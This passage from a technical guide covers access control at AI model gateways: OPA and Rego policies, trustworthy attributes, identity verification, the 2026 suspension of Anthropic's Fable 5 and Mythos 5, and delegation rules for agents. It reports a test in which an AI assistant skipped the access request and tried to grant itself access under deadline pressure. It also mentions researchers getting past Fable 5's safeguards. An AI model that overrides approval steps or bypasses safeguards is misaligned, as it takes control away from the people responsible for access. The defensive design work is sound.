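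New rules usually arrive in a **bundle**, an archive of Rego files and data. The company's bundle would contain the policy and the catalogue of models. Open Policy Agent's *Management APIs* explains that OPA can periodically download bundles from a web server and start using them without a restart. Some sidecars may therefore apply the old rules for a short time after others have switched. Long polling shortens this period because the bundle server holds each request open until it has an update or the request times out.

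A bundle can include a manifest, a small file that describes the bundle. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* lists two of its fields, `revision` and `roots`. `revision` identifies the bundle's version, which helps an administrator find out which rules a particular sidecar has. `roots` names the parts of the data that the bundle controls, so another source can supply the rest. For instance, the bundle might control the rules and the catalogue while a separate program loads clearances.

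The Open Policy Agent documentation also describes settings for saving bundles to disk and checking their signatures. A saved bundle lets OPA start when the bundle server is down. Checking signatures lets OPA reject a bundle that someone without the signing key has changed, but it doesn't catch a bad rule that an authorised person signed.

### OPA and XACML compared

| | XACML | OPA |
|---|---|---|
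| Syntax | XML, or JSON in the JACAL draft; ALFA as a short notation | Rego |
| Types | Each function accepts specified types | Input can be any JSON, and some comparisons accept mixed types |
| Answers | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate | Any JSON value, undefined, or an error |
| Conflicts | Named combining algorithms | Logic that the author writes |
| Duties for the gateway | Obligations, with a requirement to refuse if the gateway can't perform one | Extra fields in the answer, with no fixed meaning |
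| Who defines it | A standards body, with several implementations | One open-source project |

**Syntax.** The Open Policy Agent documentation translates an XACML policy for engineering documents from about 80 lines of XML into eight lines of Rego, not counting comments. The Rego is shorter partly because it expects each person to have a single nationality. XACML treats an attribute as a bag of values, so a person with French and British nationality satisfies a rule that accepts British nationals. The Rego version would refuse her if the input contained a list of both. R2 takes seven lines of Rego in the policy above, including `same_region`, and six lines in ALFA.

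XACML rejects a comparison between text and a number before the policy goes into use, but Rego accepts it and ranks all text above all numbers. If the directory supplied clearances as `"1"` instead of `1`, R1 would permit every call, and the policy would allow 555 of the 864 cases. If labels arrived as text too, R1 would work correctly but R2 would stop working, because `"3"` doesn't equal `3`. Adding `is_number(input.user.clearance)` to R1 prevents both problems, because R1 then doesn't permit calls with text clearances, and a call without a permit is refused.

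**Obligations.** The company could add a field to `decision` requiring the gateway to remove customers' names from a prompt. But a gateway that reads only `allow` will ignore the field, so the company has to make the refusal mandatory in its own gateway, as with AuthZEN.

People who want to convert XACML policies to Rego often hear that it lacks several features. Most of these limits are real, but authors can work around them:

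- Rego can't read XML or use XPath, a language for selecting parts of XML documents. It works on data in the form of JSON or YAML, as the Open Policy Agent blog explains, so another program has to convert XML first. This rarely matters for calls to models, which normally use JSON already.
- Rego has no "or" operator. Styra's *How to express OR in Rego*, by the company that created OPA, confirms this but describes several substitutes, such as repeated rules. An author can also test whether a value is `in` a list.
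- A rule can't contain nested combinations of "and" and "or". The author has to move the inner part into a separate rule, as with `security_access`. This makes policies longer but gives each part a name.
- Rego restricts the use of `not`. A variable in a negated expression must also appear in one that isn't negated, because there is no end to the values that are absent from a list. Authors also can't write `not every`, but they can use `some` with `not` to look for an exception.

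XACML's different kinds of Indeterminate, which deny-overrides depends on, are harder to convert to Rego. In Rego, a missing value usually leaves a rule without a result, so the policy author has to check for it explicitly to reproduce XACML's behaviour.

### A standard and a project

In principle, a company can move XACML policies from one vendor's product to another's. But Rego policies depend on OPA and the programs built around it, so it matters who maintains OPA.

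Styra created OPA, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, accepted it in 2018. The CNCF gave it "graduated" status, its highest level of maturity, in February 2021. In August 2025, *Note from Teemu, Tim, and Torin to the Open Policy Agent community* announced that OPA's creators and many other Styra employees had joined Apple, which uses OPA to authorize access to its cloud services. Teemu, Tim and Torin said the project's governance and licence would stay the same. They also began transferring several of Styra's tools to the CNCF project, including a control plane that builds and distributes bundles, Styra's commercial version of OPA, and Regal, which checks Rego files for common mistakes.

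Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open* reports that Apple hired Styra's founders without buying the company, and argues that this left Styra's paying customers without a clear source of support. The article is a commentary and quotes no customers, but the concern is reasonable, because open code lets a company keep using a tool without providing anyone to fix it at short notice.

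OPA is updated frequently, most recently with version 1.18.2 in July 2026, and new versions can introduce problems. Open Policy Agent's *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.14.1*, from March 2026, reversed a change in the previous version that had caused lookup failures for some users. The company should therefore run its 864 cases on each new version before the gateway uses it.

### OPA at a model gateway

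TrueFoundry offers a model gateway that can send its requests to a customer's own OPA server. The rules receive an `input` with these fields:

- `request` contains the body of the call as the caller sent it, including the prompt.
- `metadata` contains the user's identity, which the gateway takes from the login session and from a header in the request.
- `context` contains values that an administrator has configured, along with `hookType`, which shows the stage of the call at which the check takes place.

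The gateway can query OPA before it sends a prompt to a model, after the model answers, or before an agent uses a tool through MCP. R1 to R3 need the first check, because R2 has to stop a prompt before it reaches the model.

The example company would have to change the field names in its Rego policy to use it here. It could take the user from `metadata` and the requested model from `request`, look up the model's region in its own catalogue, and have the chat tool send the label in the header. A script that calls the gateway directly could put a false label in that header, so the company also has to control which programs may set it. A switch to a fallback model still needs a new decision.

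OPA also receives the full prompt in this arrangement, although R1 to R3 need only its label. The server that runs OPA and any logs of its input therefore need the same protection as the confidential documents.

TrueFoundry's product has three enforcement modes. The first blocks calls that OPA denies and also blocks calls when the OPA server fails. The second blocks denied calls but lets calls through when the server fails. The third only records what it would have blocked, which is useful for trying out new rules. TrueFoundry's documentation lists the second mode as the default in one place, but elsewhere says that calls are blocked by default when the server is unreachable. An administrator should therefore set the mode explicitly and then stop the OPA server in a test to check whether calls are blocked.

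### Protecting the decision point

A decision point needs protection from the callers whose requests it evaluates, because anyone who can change its rules can allow access to every model without changing the gateway. OPA's server has one interface for requesting decisions and another for managing rules, and by default any caller that can connect can use both. Since version 1.0, the server by default accepts connections only from its own machine, which blocks other computers but not other programs on that machine.

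OPA's decision interface can also be vulnerable, as a flaw disclosed in May 2025 shows. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-46569* (2025), an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could insert Rego code through a request's URL path. The code couldn't make OPA return other data, but it could make a query succeed or fail, which in some circumstances led to a wrong decision. It could also keep the server too busy to answer other requests. GitLab rates the flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10.

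The flaw affected standalone servers in two situations. In one, people on an untrusted network could reach the server, and the rules that restricted access to it didn't compare paths exactly. In the other, the service that called OPA copied text from outsiders into the path. A gateway might do this if it used a team's name to select a policy. It is safer to use a fixed path and put all values from the caller in the body of the request.

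GitLab doesn't count a server as affected if its owner knowingly left it open on a network with no access restrictions. Anyone who can reach such a server already has simpler and broader access than the flaw would provide.

Version 1.4.0 fixed the problem. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2025-46569* (2025), also recommends limiting access to the local machine or trusted networks. The example company can do this by running OPA as a sidecar that only the gateway can reach, blocking the interface for changing rules, and accepting new rules only in signed bundles. It also has to keep OPA up to date, since flaws can come from the code OPA relies on. In June 2026, for example, Open Policy Agent released *github open-policy-agent/opa v1.17.1* to fix vulnerabilities in Go's standard library, without changing any of OPA's own code.

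## Obtaining attributes that can be trusted

Suppose the personnel office records a new lawyer's region as the US, although she works in Paris. The gateway and OPA apply the rules correctly, but her recorded region matches the US model's, so her requests pass R2 and her confidential contracts leave the EU every day. For each attribute, the company therefore needs to know who supplies it, how to check it, how old it may be and who could falsify it.

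### Where the company's values come from

The example company might settle on these answers:

| Attribute | Who supplies it | How someone checks it | Oldest acceptable value | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Personnel office | Managers confirm each move | Two days | Personnel staff |
| Region | Personnel office | Comparison with the employment contract | Two days | Personnel staff |
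| Clearance | Security office | Background check and yearly review | A few minutes | Administrators of the register |
| Identity check | Login service | The login itself | 24 hours | Someone with a stolen device or password |
| Prompt's label | Document system, user or classifier | People label a sample again | New for every prompt | Anyone who retypes or rewords the text |
| Model's region | Gateway team | Comparison with the provider's contract | Updated before any move | Gateway staff, or a provider that moves the model without notice |

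Attributes also need definitions. The Paris lawyer is still an EU employee while she visits New York. If R2 depended on where she is, the company would need her device's location, which is much easier to fake than an employment contract.

The way an attribute's value reaches the decision point affects how far the company can rely on it. A value from a directory is only as current as the directory's last update. A value can also come from a signed token, which is a record that the login service issues when someone logs in. The token lists attributes such as her department and clearance, and the login service signs it with a private key. The gateway can verify the signature without contacting another service. A valid signature proves who issued the token and that nobody has changed it, but the values may have been wrong when it was issued or may have become outdated since.

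The delays at each step add up. If personnel changes reach the directory once a night and a token lasts eight hours, the department in a token can be 32 hours out of date. That is acceptable for a department but not for a clearance that the security office has just withdrawn. The company could put department and region in the token and look up the clearance at each call.

A caller's own claim is the least reliable source of an attribute, but it is safe to accept if a false claim can only reduce the caller's access. The chat tool can let an employee raise a prompt's label from internal to confidential, because R1 to R3 permit a call at the higher label only if they would also permit it at the lower one. Lowering a label should require someone else's approval.

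### When a classifier supplies the label

Most prompts are new text that nobody has labelled, so the company may have to use a classifier to label them. Suppose it marks 2% of confidential prompts as internal. If EU staff with confidential clearance send 1,000 confidential prompts to the general model in the US, R2 should deny all of them. But R2 doesn't apply to the 20 marked internal, and R1 permits them. The same mistake lets someone with internal clearance send confidential text that R1 should deny.

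Classifiers also label prompts as confidential when they are not. If the company's 600 employees each send ten prompts a day and 10% are confidential, the classifier processes 600 confidential prompts and 5,400 others each day. It labels 588 of the confidential prompts correctly and misses 12. If it wrongly labels 1% of the others as confidential, that adds 54 false alarms, so about one in twelve of its confidential labels is wrong. A false alarm blocks work only when the sender lacks the clearance or has chosen a model in another region.

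The company can reduce the misses by setting the classifier to assign the higher label in uncertain cases, but this produces more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same trade-off in classifiers that detect requests for help with hacking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It later trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks one known way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

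Using two sources of labels helps more. If the document system correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 confidential prompts, the classifier has to classify only the other 100. At the same 2% error rate, it would miss two prompts instead of 20. It would probably miss more than two, because a retyped paragraph lacks the headings and markings that make a confidential document easy to recognise. At a 10% error rate, it would miss ten.

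### Levels of identity assurance

A correct directory is of little use if the wrong person logs in. The fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63), from 2025, provides three scales for confidence in an identity, each with three levels.

| Scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (IAL): who is this person? | Basic evidence, checked against credible records | Stronger evidence and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | A supervised session on site, where trained staff also collect a biometric |
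| Authentication (AAL): is the same person logging in now? | One factor, such as a password | Two different factors | Two factors, including a key that resists phishing and can't be copied off its device |
| Federation (FAL): can another system rely on the login? | A signed token | Added protection against someone injecting a token from another login | The user also proves possession of a key, so a stolen token isn't enough |

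A high level on one scale doesn't make up for a low level on another. Checking someone's passport in person achieves little if anyone who guesses her password can log in as her. The example company met its employees when it hired them, so for R3 it mainly needs stronger authentication. It could count an identity check as current only if the employee has logged in at AAL3 within the past 24 hours.

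None of these levels establishes someone's clearance or nationality. A US driving licence is evidence of who a person is, but states also issue licences to people who aren't citizens.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic had to apply a rule about nationality but had no source for that attribute. On 9 June it had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards.

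Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also covered many of Anthropic's own employees (Gold, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

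The Commerce Department issued the order as a requirement to obtain an export licence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the department feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. In its later tests, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

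Anthropic shut both models off for all customers that evening. It had, as Anthropic put it, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The restriction applied to foreign nationals, a legal category that is harder to check than it sounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a foreign national, for this purpose, is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A foreign passport doesn't show whether the restriction covered a user, because its holder may be a lawful resident. A user's location doesn't either, since the restriction covered foreign nationals in Ohio but not American citizens in Paris.

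Anthropic also could not see many users because they reached the models through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned these companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that compliance might extend to internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sent prompts to the two models. It advised them to find every such connection, including fallback settings, and work out which foreign nationals could use it.

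Anthropic was probably better able to apply the rule to its own staff than to its customers, because US employers have to record whether a new employee is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another right to work. It had no such records for customers, and it said Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

The example company would face the same choice on a smaller scale if a similar order covered its security model. Suppose the security department has 50 people, eight of whom are foreign nationals under the order, but the directory records only where each person works.

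| What the company does | Foreign nationals wrongly allowed | Others wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 42 |
| Allows everyone | 8 | 0 |
| Allows only staff in the US region | 5 | 6 |

The last row assumes that five of the eight foreign nationals work in the US and that six Americans work in the EU. Using region in place of nationality breaks the rule and also refuses people who should have access. So when no source supplies the attribute a rule depends on, an organization has to either refuse everyone or break the rule until someone collects the missing values. The company could check 50 people's documents within days, but Anthropic couldn't check its customers' documents in 90 minutes.

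Trying again doesn't fix this problem, as it can when a value is missing from a single request. Before a new rule is accepted, the staff who write it should name the source of each attribute it uses.

The Commerce Department allowed limited access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted a list of organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign national employees. For these users, the relevant attribute became employment by a listed organisation, which the organisation's directory can supply, instead of nationality. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and promised the government expanded early access to future models for testing. Lifting the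 controls removed the requirement to verify the general public's nationality, which nobody had found a way to do.

The order's legal basis is also uncertain. US export rules restrict the release of technology to foreign nationals, but someone who sends a prompt gets an answer, not the model's weights or code. A Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that answer as a release of the technology. The department might reply that a rival can train its own model on many such answers, a practice known as distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on grounds similar to the essay's.

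### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI has spent 2026 building a source for an attribute its models' safeguards lacked, namely whether the user is a verified security professional. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need with the prompt "find vulnerabilities in my code". A defender and an attacker might send the same words, so a content filter can't tell them apart.

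The programme began as a pilot in February. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals proved their identity with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

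With Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Red adds models built for security work and covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is limited to approved organisations.

OpenAI also strengthened the login. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key, and the user's device proves that it holds the key without revealing it. Software passkeys can synchronise between devices, so someone who takes over the account that stores them may get a copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September 2026, though OpenAI's help pages gave existing members until 1 October.

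The passkey has to stay on a physical security key that nobody can copy. When a member registers a key, it sends signed information about its model, so OpenAI can verify that it is a suitable device and not software imitating one. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, according to OpenAI's offer quoted in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*, in which case OpenAI relies on their word.

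Daybreak combines roles and attributes:

| Part of Daybreak | How it works |
|---|---|
| Approval for Blue or Red | Like a role: OpenAI assigns it, and it brings a fixed set of permissions for each model |
| Access for particular employees | A role in the literal sense: the organisation's administrator creates it and assigns people to it |
| Switching Daybreak on for a request | Like activating a role in a session: approved users keep the standard safeguards for other work |
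| Paid plan, account security and hardware key | Like attributes: an individual can lose access if one of them no longer meets the requirements |
| Network address, for the model GPT-6 Cyber | An attribute of the circumstances: the call must come from an approved address |
| Permission to test the target system | An attribute that the user asserts |

Overall, Daybreak resembles the role-centric systems that Kuhn and colleagues describe, with the tier as the maximum.

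The last row is the weakest part of the scheme. OpenAI allows members to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and makes them responsible for staying within those limits. There is no general register of who may attack which computer. A verified professional who lies about the target still has a valid identity and key and the right tier, so OpenAI must rely on its remaining safeguards and on monitoring to notice the misuse. Verification still helps because OpenAI can identify the member and close their account.

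### Access for a list of organisations

Anthropic took a narrower approach with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April it gave access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. By June the access programme, Project Glasswing, included about 200, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained*.

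Membership works like a role that Anthropic assigns to an organisation. Anthropic keeps the membership list itself, so it doesn't need an outside source for this attribute. It also has far fewer applicants to examine than a programme for thousands of individuals would. But the list identifies organisations, so each member still has to decide which of its employees may use the model and remove access for those who leave.

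The objection to such a list is that somebody has to choose who gets on it. Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. A small hospital may need to find flaws in its software as urgently as a bank does, but it is less likely to be on a list of 40. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, though the company has also used short lists. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that in June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners.

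### False identities and failed checks

Forged and borrowed documents need different checks. OpenAI runs a separate identity check for organisations that use its API. Among the common reasons it lists for failing, an altered document or a screenshot suggests forgery, while a portrait that doesn't match the applicant's selfie suggests that the document belongs to someone else. Neither check stops someone from passing with their own document and then selling the account. Requiring a hardware key makes the sale less convenient because the buyer needs the physical key, but the seller can post it to them.

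Companies can also hide who they are. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* describes Anthropic's ban on customers that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by entities in China and certain other countries. The ban was meant to stop firms in those countries from getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere.

A rule like this needs a record of ownership and a method for counting indirect shares. If a Chinese firm owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the customer, multiplying the shares gives 36%, yet each stake is a majority. Ownership is at least easier to check than the nationality of every user, because it changes slowly and there are far fewer companies than users.

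Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has also often accused foreign laboratories, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities by querying them systematically. If the accusations are true, rules about who may be a customer haven't kept determined competitors out.

Verification can also reject people who are entitled to access. Around 19 August 2026, some approved Daybreak Blue members lost access. In a forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue and asked them to verify their identity again. Several replied that the new check rejected them, and some were locked out after three attempts. Support staff told one member, who had used Daybreak for more than a month before the error, that they could not restore his earlier result or change the new one.

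These reports come from users, and OpenAI described the affected group as limited. But OpenAI calls the original fault "our error" and confirms that support can't override a verification decision. It hasn't explained whether the fault let in people who should have failed verification. For access control, "verified" is an attribute like any other, and its source needs a way to correct mistakes.

### Privacy and exclusion

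The privacy objection is that people have to hand over sensitive documents to use a tool for lawful work. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum complaint about identity checks for OpenAI's advanced models in general, objects that a user can submit a government document, pass the check and still be refused without an explanation.

OpenAI's best defence of Daybreak is that the programme is optional. People who decline can still use ChatGPT and most general models with standard safeguards. That is reasonable for most users, but it doesn't much help an independent security researcher whose ordinary work triggers those safeguards.

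Other people can't join even if they are willing to show a document. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals must be at least 18, pay for a plan and own a suitable security key. Some work accounts can't use the required security settings. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member who had had access since April says OpenAI's support staff advised them to open a personal account for this reason, and that they then failed the new check.

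If support staff could override a failed check or bypass the login, an impostor could try to talk them into it, which is an argument for a strict policy. But OpenAI's strict policy also left members without a remedy when the company made the mistake. A provider could reduce this problem by sending appeals to a second reviewer who re-examines the evidence, so that no single member of staff could grant access over the phone.

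The example company can avoid much of the privacy problem. R3 needs only the time of the last successful identity check, so the company can apply it without keeping copies of passports. If the company needed to apply a rule about nationality, the personnel office could examine the documents and send the decision point a yes or no, without revealing anyone's nationality.

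## Deciding for agents that act on someone's behalf

When one of the company's 40 agents calls a model, the agent and the employee who gave it the task may have different rights. The employee also can't approve the calls in advance, because the agent chooses them as it works. If she asks it why a delivery is late, she doesn't know how many prompts it will send or which documents it will put in them. It may also pass part of the job to a second agent that she has never heard of.

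### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that has been led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose the company has a support agent that answers questions about customers' problems. It can search support tickets, including notes marked internal, and sends what it finds to the general model on EU servers. A marketing assistant with public clearance asks it why a customer cancelled. The agent finds an internal note, sends it to the model and gives her a summary. She couldn't have opened the note herself, but the agent used only rights the company had given it.

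When a person calls a model directly, R1 mostly detects text that has already reached the wrong employee. With an agent, the text reaches the employee only after the model has answered, so R1 can still prevent the disclosure if the gateway applies it using her clearance. Stopping the agent from retrieving the note at all is safer. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend limiting each search to what the user may see, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). An agent shouldn't be able to get a record that its user can't get through the ordinary application.

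An agent can misuse its access rights without any attacker. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes a test in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team's assistant could file requests for access to other systems. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access itself. Under a shared administrator account, such an attempt can succeed, and the log then shows that an administrator made the change but not who wanted it.

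### Working out R4

R4 requires the agent's grant and the employee's own rights to cover the same call. The company has granted the support agent public and internal prompts to the general EU model, which makes two combinations of model and label. The marketing assistant may send public prompts to the three models other than the security model, which makes three:

```
agent    = { general-eu/public, general-eu/internal }
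employee = { general-eu/public, general-us/public, small-eu/public }

agent ∩ employee = { general-eu/public }
```

The agent can therefore make only one kind of call for her. The table compares R4 with other ways to treat the two sets of rights. The last column shows how many calls are permitted if the support agent attempts all 864 cases, each for an employee with the profile in question.

| What the gateway checks | Combinations for the marketing assistant | Permitted out of 864 |
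|---|---|---|
| Both must permit (R4) | 1 | 120 |
| The agent's grant alone | 2 | 144 |
| The employee's rights alone | 3 | 407 |
| Either may permit | 4 | 431 |

If the gateway checks only the agent's grant, it wrongly permits 24 cases, one for each profile with public clearance. In each case, the employee can use an internal document through the agent.

If only the employee's rights are checked, the agent has all the rights of whoever uses it. When a security engineer in the US asks the support agent a question, it can send confidential prompts to the security model, which has nothing to do with customer support.

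Adding the agent's rights to the employee's gives the two together access that neither has alone. A developer could cause this by accident, for example by having the agent try the employee's credentials first and then its own if the gateway rejects the request.

R4 also blocks some useful work. An internal note may contain one harmless sentence that would answer the marketing assistant's question, but the agent acting for her can't send the note to the model. Someone with internal clearance has to extract the sentence and relabel it.

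Agents that run overnight may have no employee waiting for the result. As worded, R4 blocks all their calls because it requires a person who could make the same call. The company can name a responsible employee for each of these agents, and that employee's rights then limit what the agent can do. If the employee leaves, the agent stops working until the company names someone else.

### When one agent hands work to another

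With several agents in a row, every grant has to cover the call:

allowed = employee ∩ grant₁ ∩ grant₂ ∩ … ∩ grantₙ

An intersection never contains anything that was missing from one of its parts, so each handover leaves the rights the same or reduces them.

Suppose a product manager with internal clearance asks the support agent about a complaint, and the agent passes a long ticket to a summary agent. The product manager may send public or internal prompts to any of the three ordinary models, which gives six combinations. The support agent's grant allows only two of these. The summary agent may send any prompt to the small model but only public prompts to the general EU model, so the only combination left is public prompts to the general EU model.

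If the gateway checked only the product manager and the summary agent, it would allow three combinations, including internal prompts to the small model. The support agent could then use a model outside its own grant by handing the work to the summary agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, rules this out by requiring that delegated permissions never exceed those of the party that delegates them. It also lets an organisation limit the length of a delegation chain.

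One objection to limiting delegates to the rights of whoever delegated the work is that people often delegate because the other party can do something they can't. In Vuppala's design, an assistant can't change anyone's access, so a separate service makes the change using its own rights. That service could also become a confused deputy if it relied on the assistant's description of what someone had approved. It therefore reads the account, dashboard and access level from the approval record, and confirms that the approver still has authority over the dashboard. The limit on delegated rights doesn't extend to such a service, which needs its own rules.

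### How both identities reach the decision point

The gateway can't apply R4 if it receives only one identity. When an agent uses an employee's password or token, the call appears to come from the employee. Security engineers call this impersonation, and NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that it has quickly become common for people to share their credentials with agents. When an agent uses a fixed key instead, the gateway receives only the agent's identity.

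OAuth is the usual standard for giving a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, OAuth 2.0 is designed for cases where a person consents on the spot and one program connects directly to one service. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged therefore end up with agents that impersonate their users or hold keys that allow too much.

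An extension to OAuth removes much of this difficulty. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to trade one token for another, and their document has been a proposed standard since January 2020. At the example company, the exchange could work like this:

1. The marketing assistant logs in, and the login service issues a token that identifies her.
2. The support agent logs in with its own credential and receives a token that identifies the agent.
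3. The agent sends both tokens to the login service and requests one for the gateway.
4. The login service checks that this agent may act for her. Her token can include a claim called `may_act` that names the permitted agent.
5. The login service issues a new signed token with both identities, and the agent presents it to the gateway.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
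  "aud": "https://gateway.example.com",
  "sub": "assistant@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "model_call",
      "identifier": "general-eu",
      "labels": [1, 2] }
  ],
  "iat": 1791358200,
  "exp": 1791358800
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the employee, and `act`, the actor claim, identifies the agent. The token expires ten minutes after the login service issues it. The `authorization_details` field limits the token to particular models and labels. It comes from another extension, Rich Authorization Requests.

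Jones and colleagues also allow impersonation tokens, which omit `act`. The gateway can't distinguish these from tokens for direct calls by the employee, so the company should configure its login service never to issue impersonation tokens to agents.

For step 2, the agent needs its own credential. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, suggest SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities. The software that implements SPIFFE can examine a program before issuing its identity, a step called attestation. The identity establishes which program is calling but not whose instructions it is following, so it stays valid even if the support agent reads a ticket with malicious instructions.

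In a chain, the `act` claim of the summary agent can contain another `act` claim for the support agent. But according to the first version of an IETF draft on actor chains, these earlier agents are "informational only" in the existing standard, so the gateway shouldn't base its decision on them. Instead, the company can have the login service remove from `authorization_details`, at each exchange, whatever the next agent's grant doesn't cover. The summary agent's token then lists only public prompts to the general EU model, and the gateway doesn't have to reconstruct the chain.

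XACML has long allowed a request to name several parties. The employee goes in the category `access-subject`, and the agents that pass on her request go in `intermediary-subject`. XACML has no standard way to record the order of the intermediaries. The order doesn't affect R4's result, but an investigator would want to know which agent called which. The AuthZEN format has only one subject, so the gateway can put the employee there and the agent in `context`.

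### R4 in Rego

The company can add R4 to the policy it wrote for Open Policy Agent:

```rego
deny contains "R4" if {
  not direct_call
  not agent_covered
}

direct_call if input.caller_type == "person"

agent_covered if {
  input.label in data.grants[input.agent][input.model]
  input.label in input.delegated[input.model]
}
```

The gateway still puts the employee in `input.user`, so R1 to R3 still check her rights. R4 adds the check on the agent. The first line of `agent_covered` looks up the agent's current grant, so if an administrator withdraws the grant, the change takes effect without waiting for tokens to expire. The second line compares the label with the rights left in the token, which the gateway copies into `input.delegated`.

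The gateway has to set `caller_type` from the credential, because an agent that could identify itself as a person would avoid R4. If the field is missing, OPA treats the call as an agent's and refuses it unless the other values show a valid grant.

For the marketing assistant's question about the internal note, OPA returns:

```json
{ "result": { "allow": false, "denied_by": [] } }
```

The agent's grant covers the call, so R4 doesn't deny it, but R1 doesn't permit it because her clearance is 1 and the label is 2. The empty list is correct but unhelpful, so the company might add a message saying that no rule permits the call.

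### Proposals for agent identity

Token exchange is ready to use, but most of the work specific to agents is still at the stage of drafts and proposals.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, so that tokens can carry information about an agent as well as its user. It also suggests a way for someone with several agents to set limits for all of them in one place.

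The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends explicit delegation over impersonation, with a token that identifies both the user and the agent. In a response to NIST, the foundation (2026) added that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

Two individual IETF drafts address gaps in OAuth token exchange. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve a chain of agents across several exchanges, which differ in how much of the chain other services can see and whether they can verify it. A company may want a full record for its own investigators without showing an outside provider how its agents work together. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) seeks a consistent way to describe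 who acts for whom across organisations.

NIST began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which consists mostly of questions and drew more than 600 responses. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) followed with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles include giving each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and making its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also include keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

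| Proposal | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, by Jones and colleagues | IETF proposed standard | January 2020 |
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | Research proposal | January 2025 |
| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | Proposal | September 2025 |
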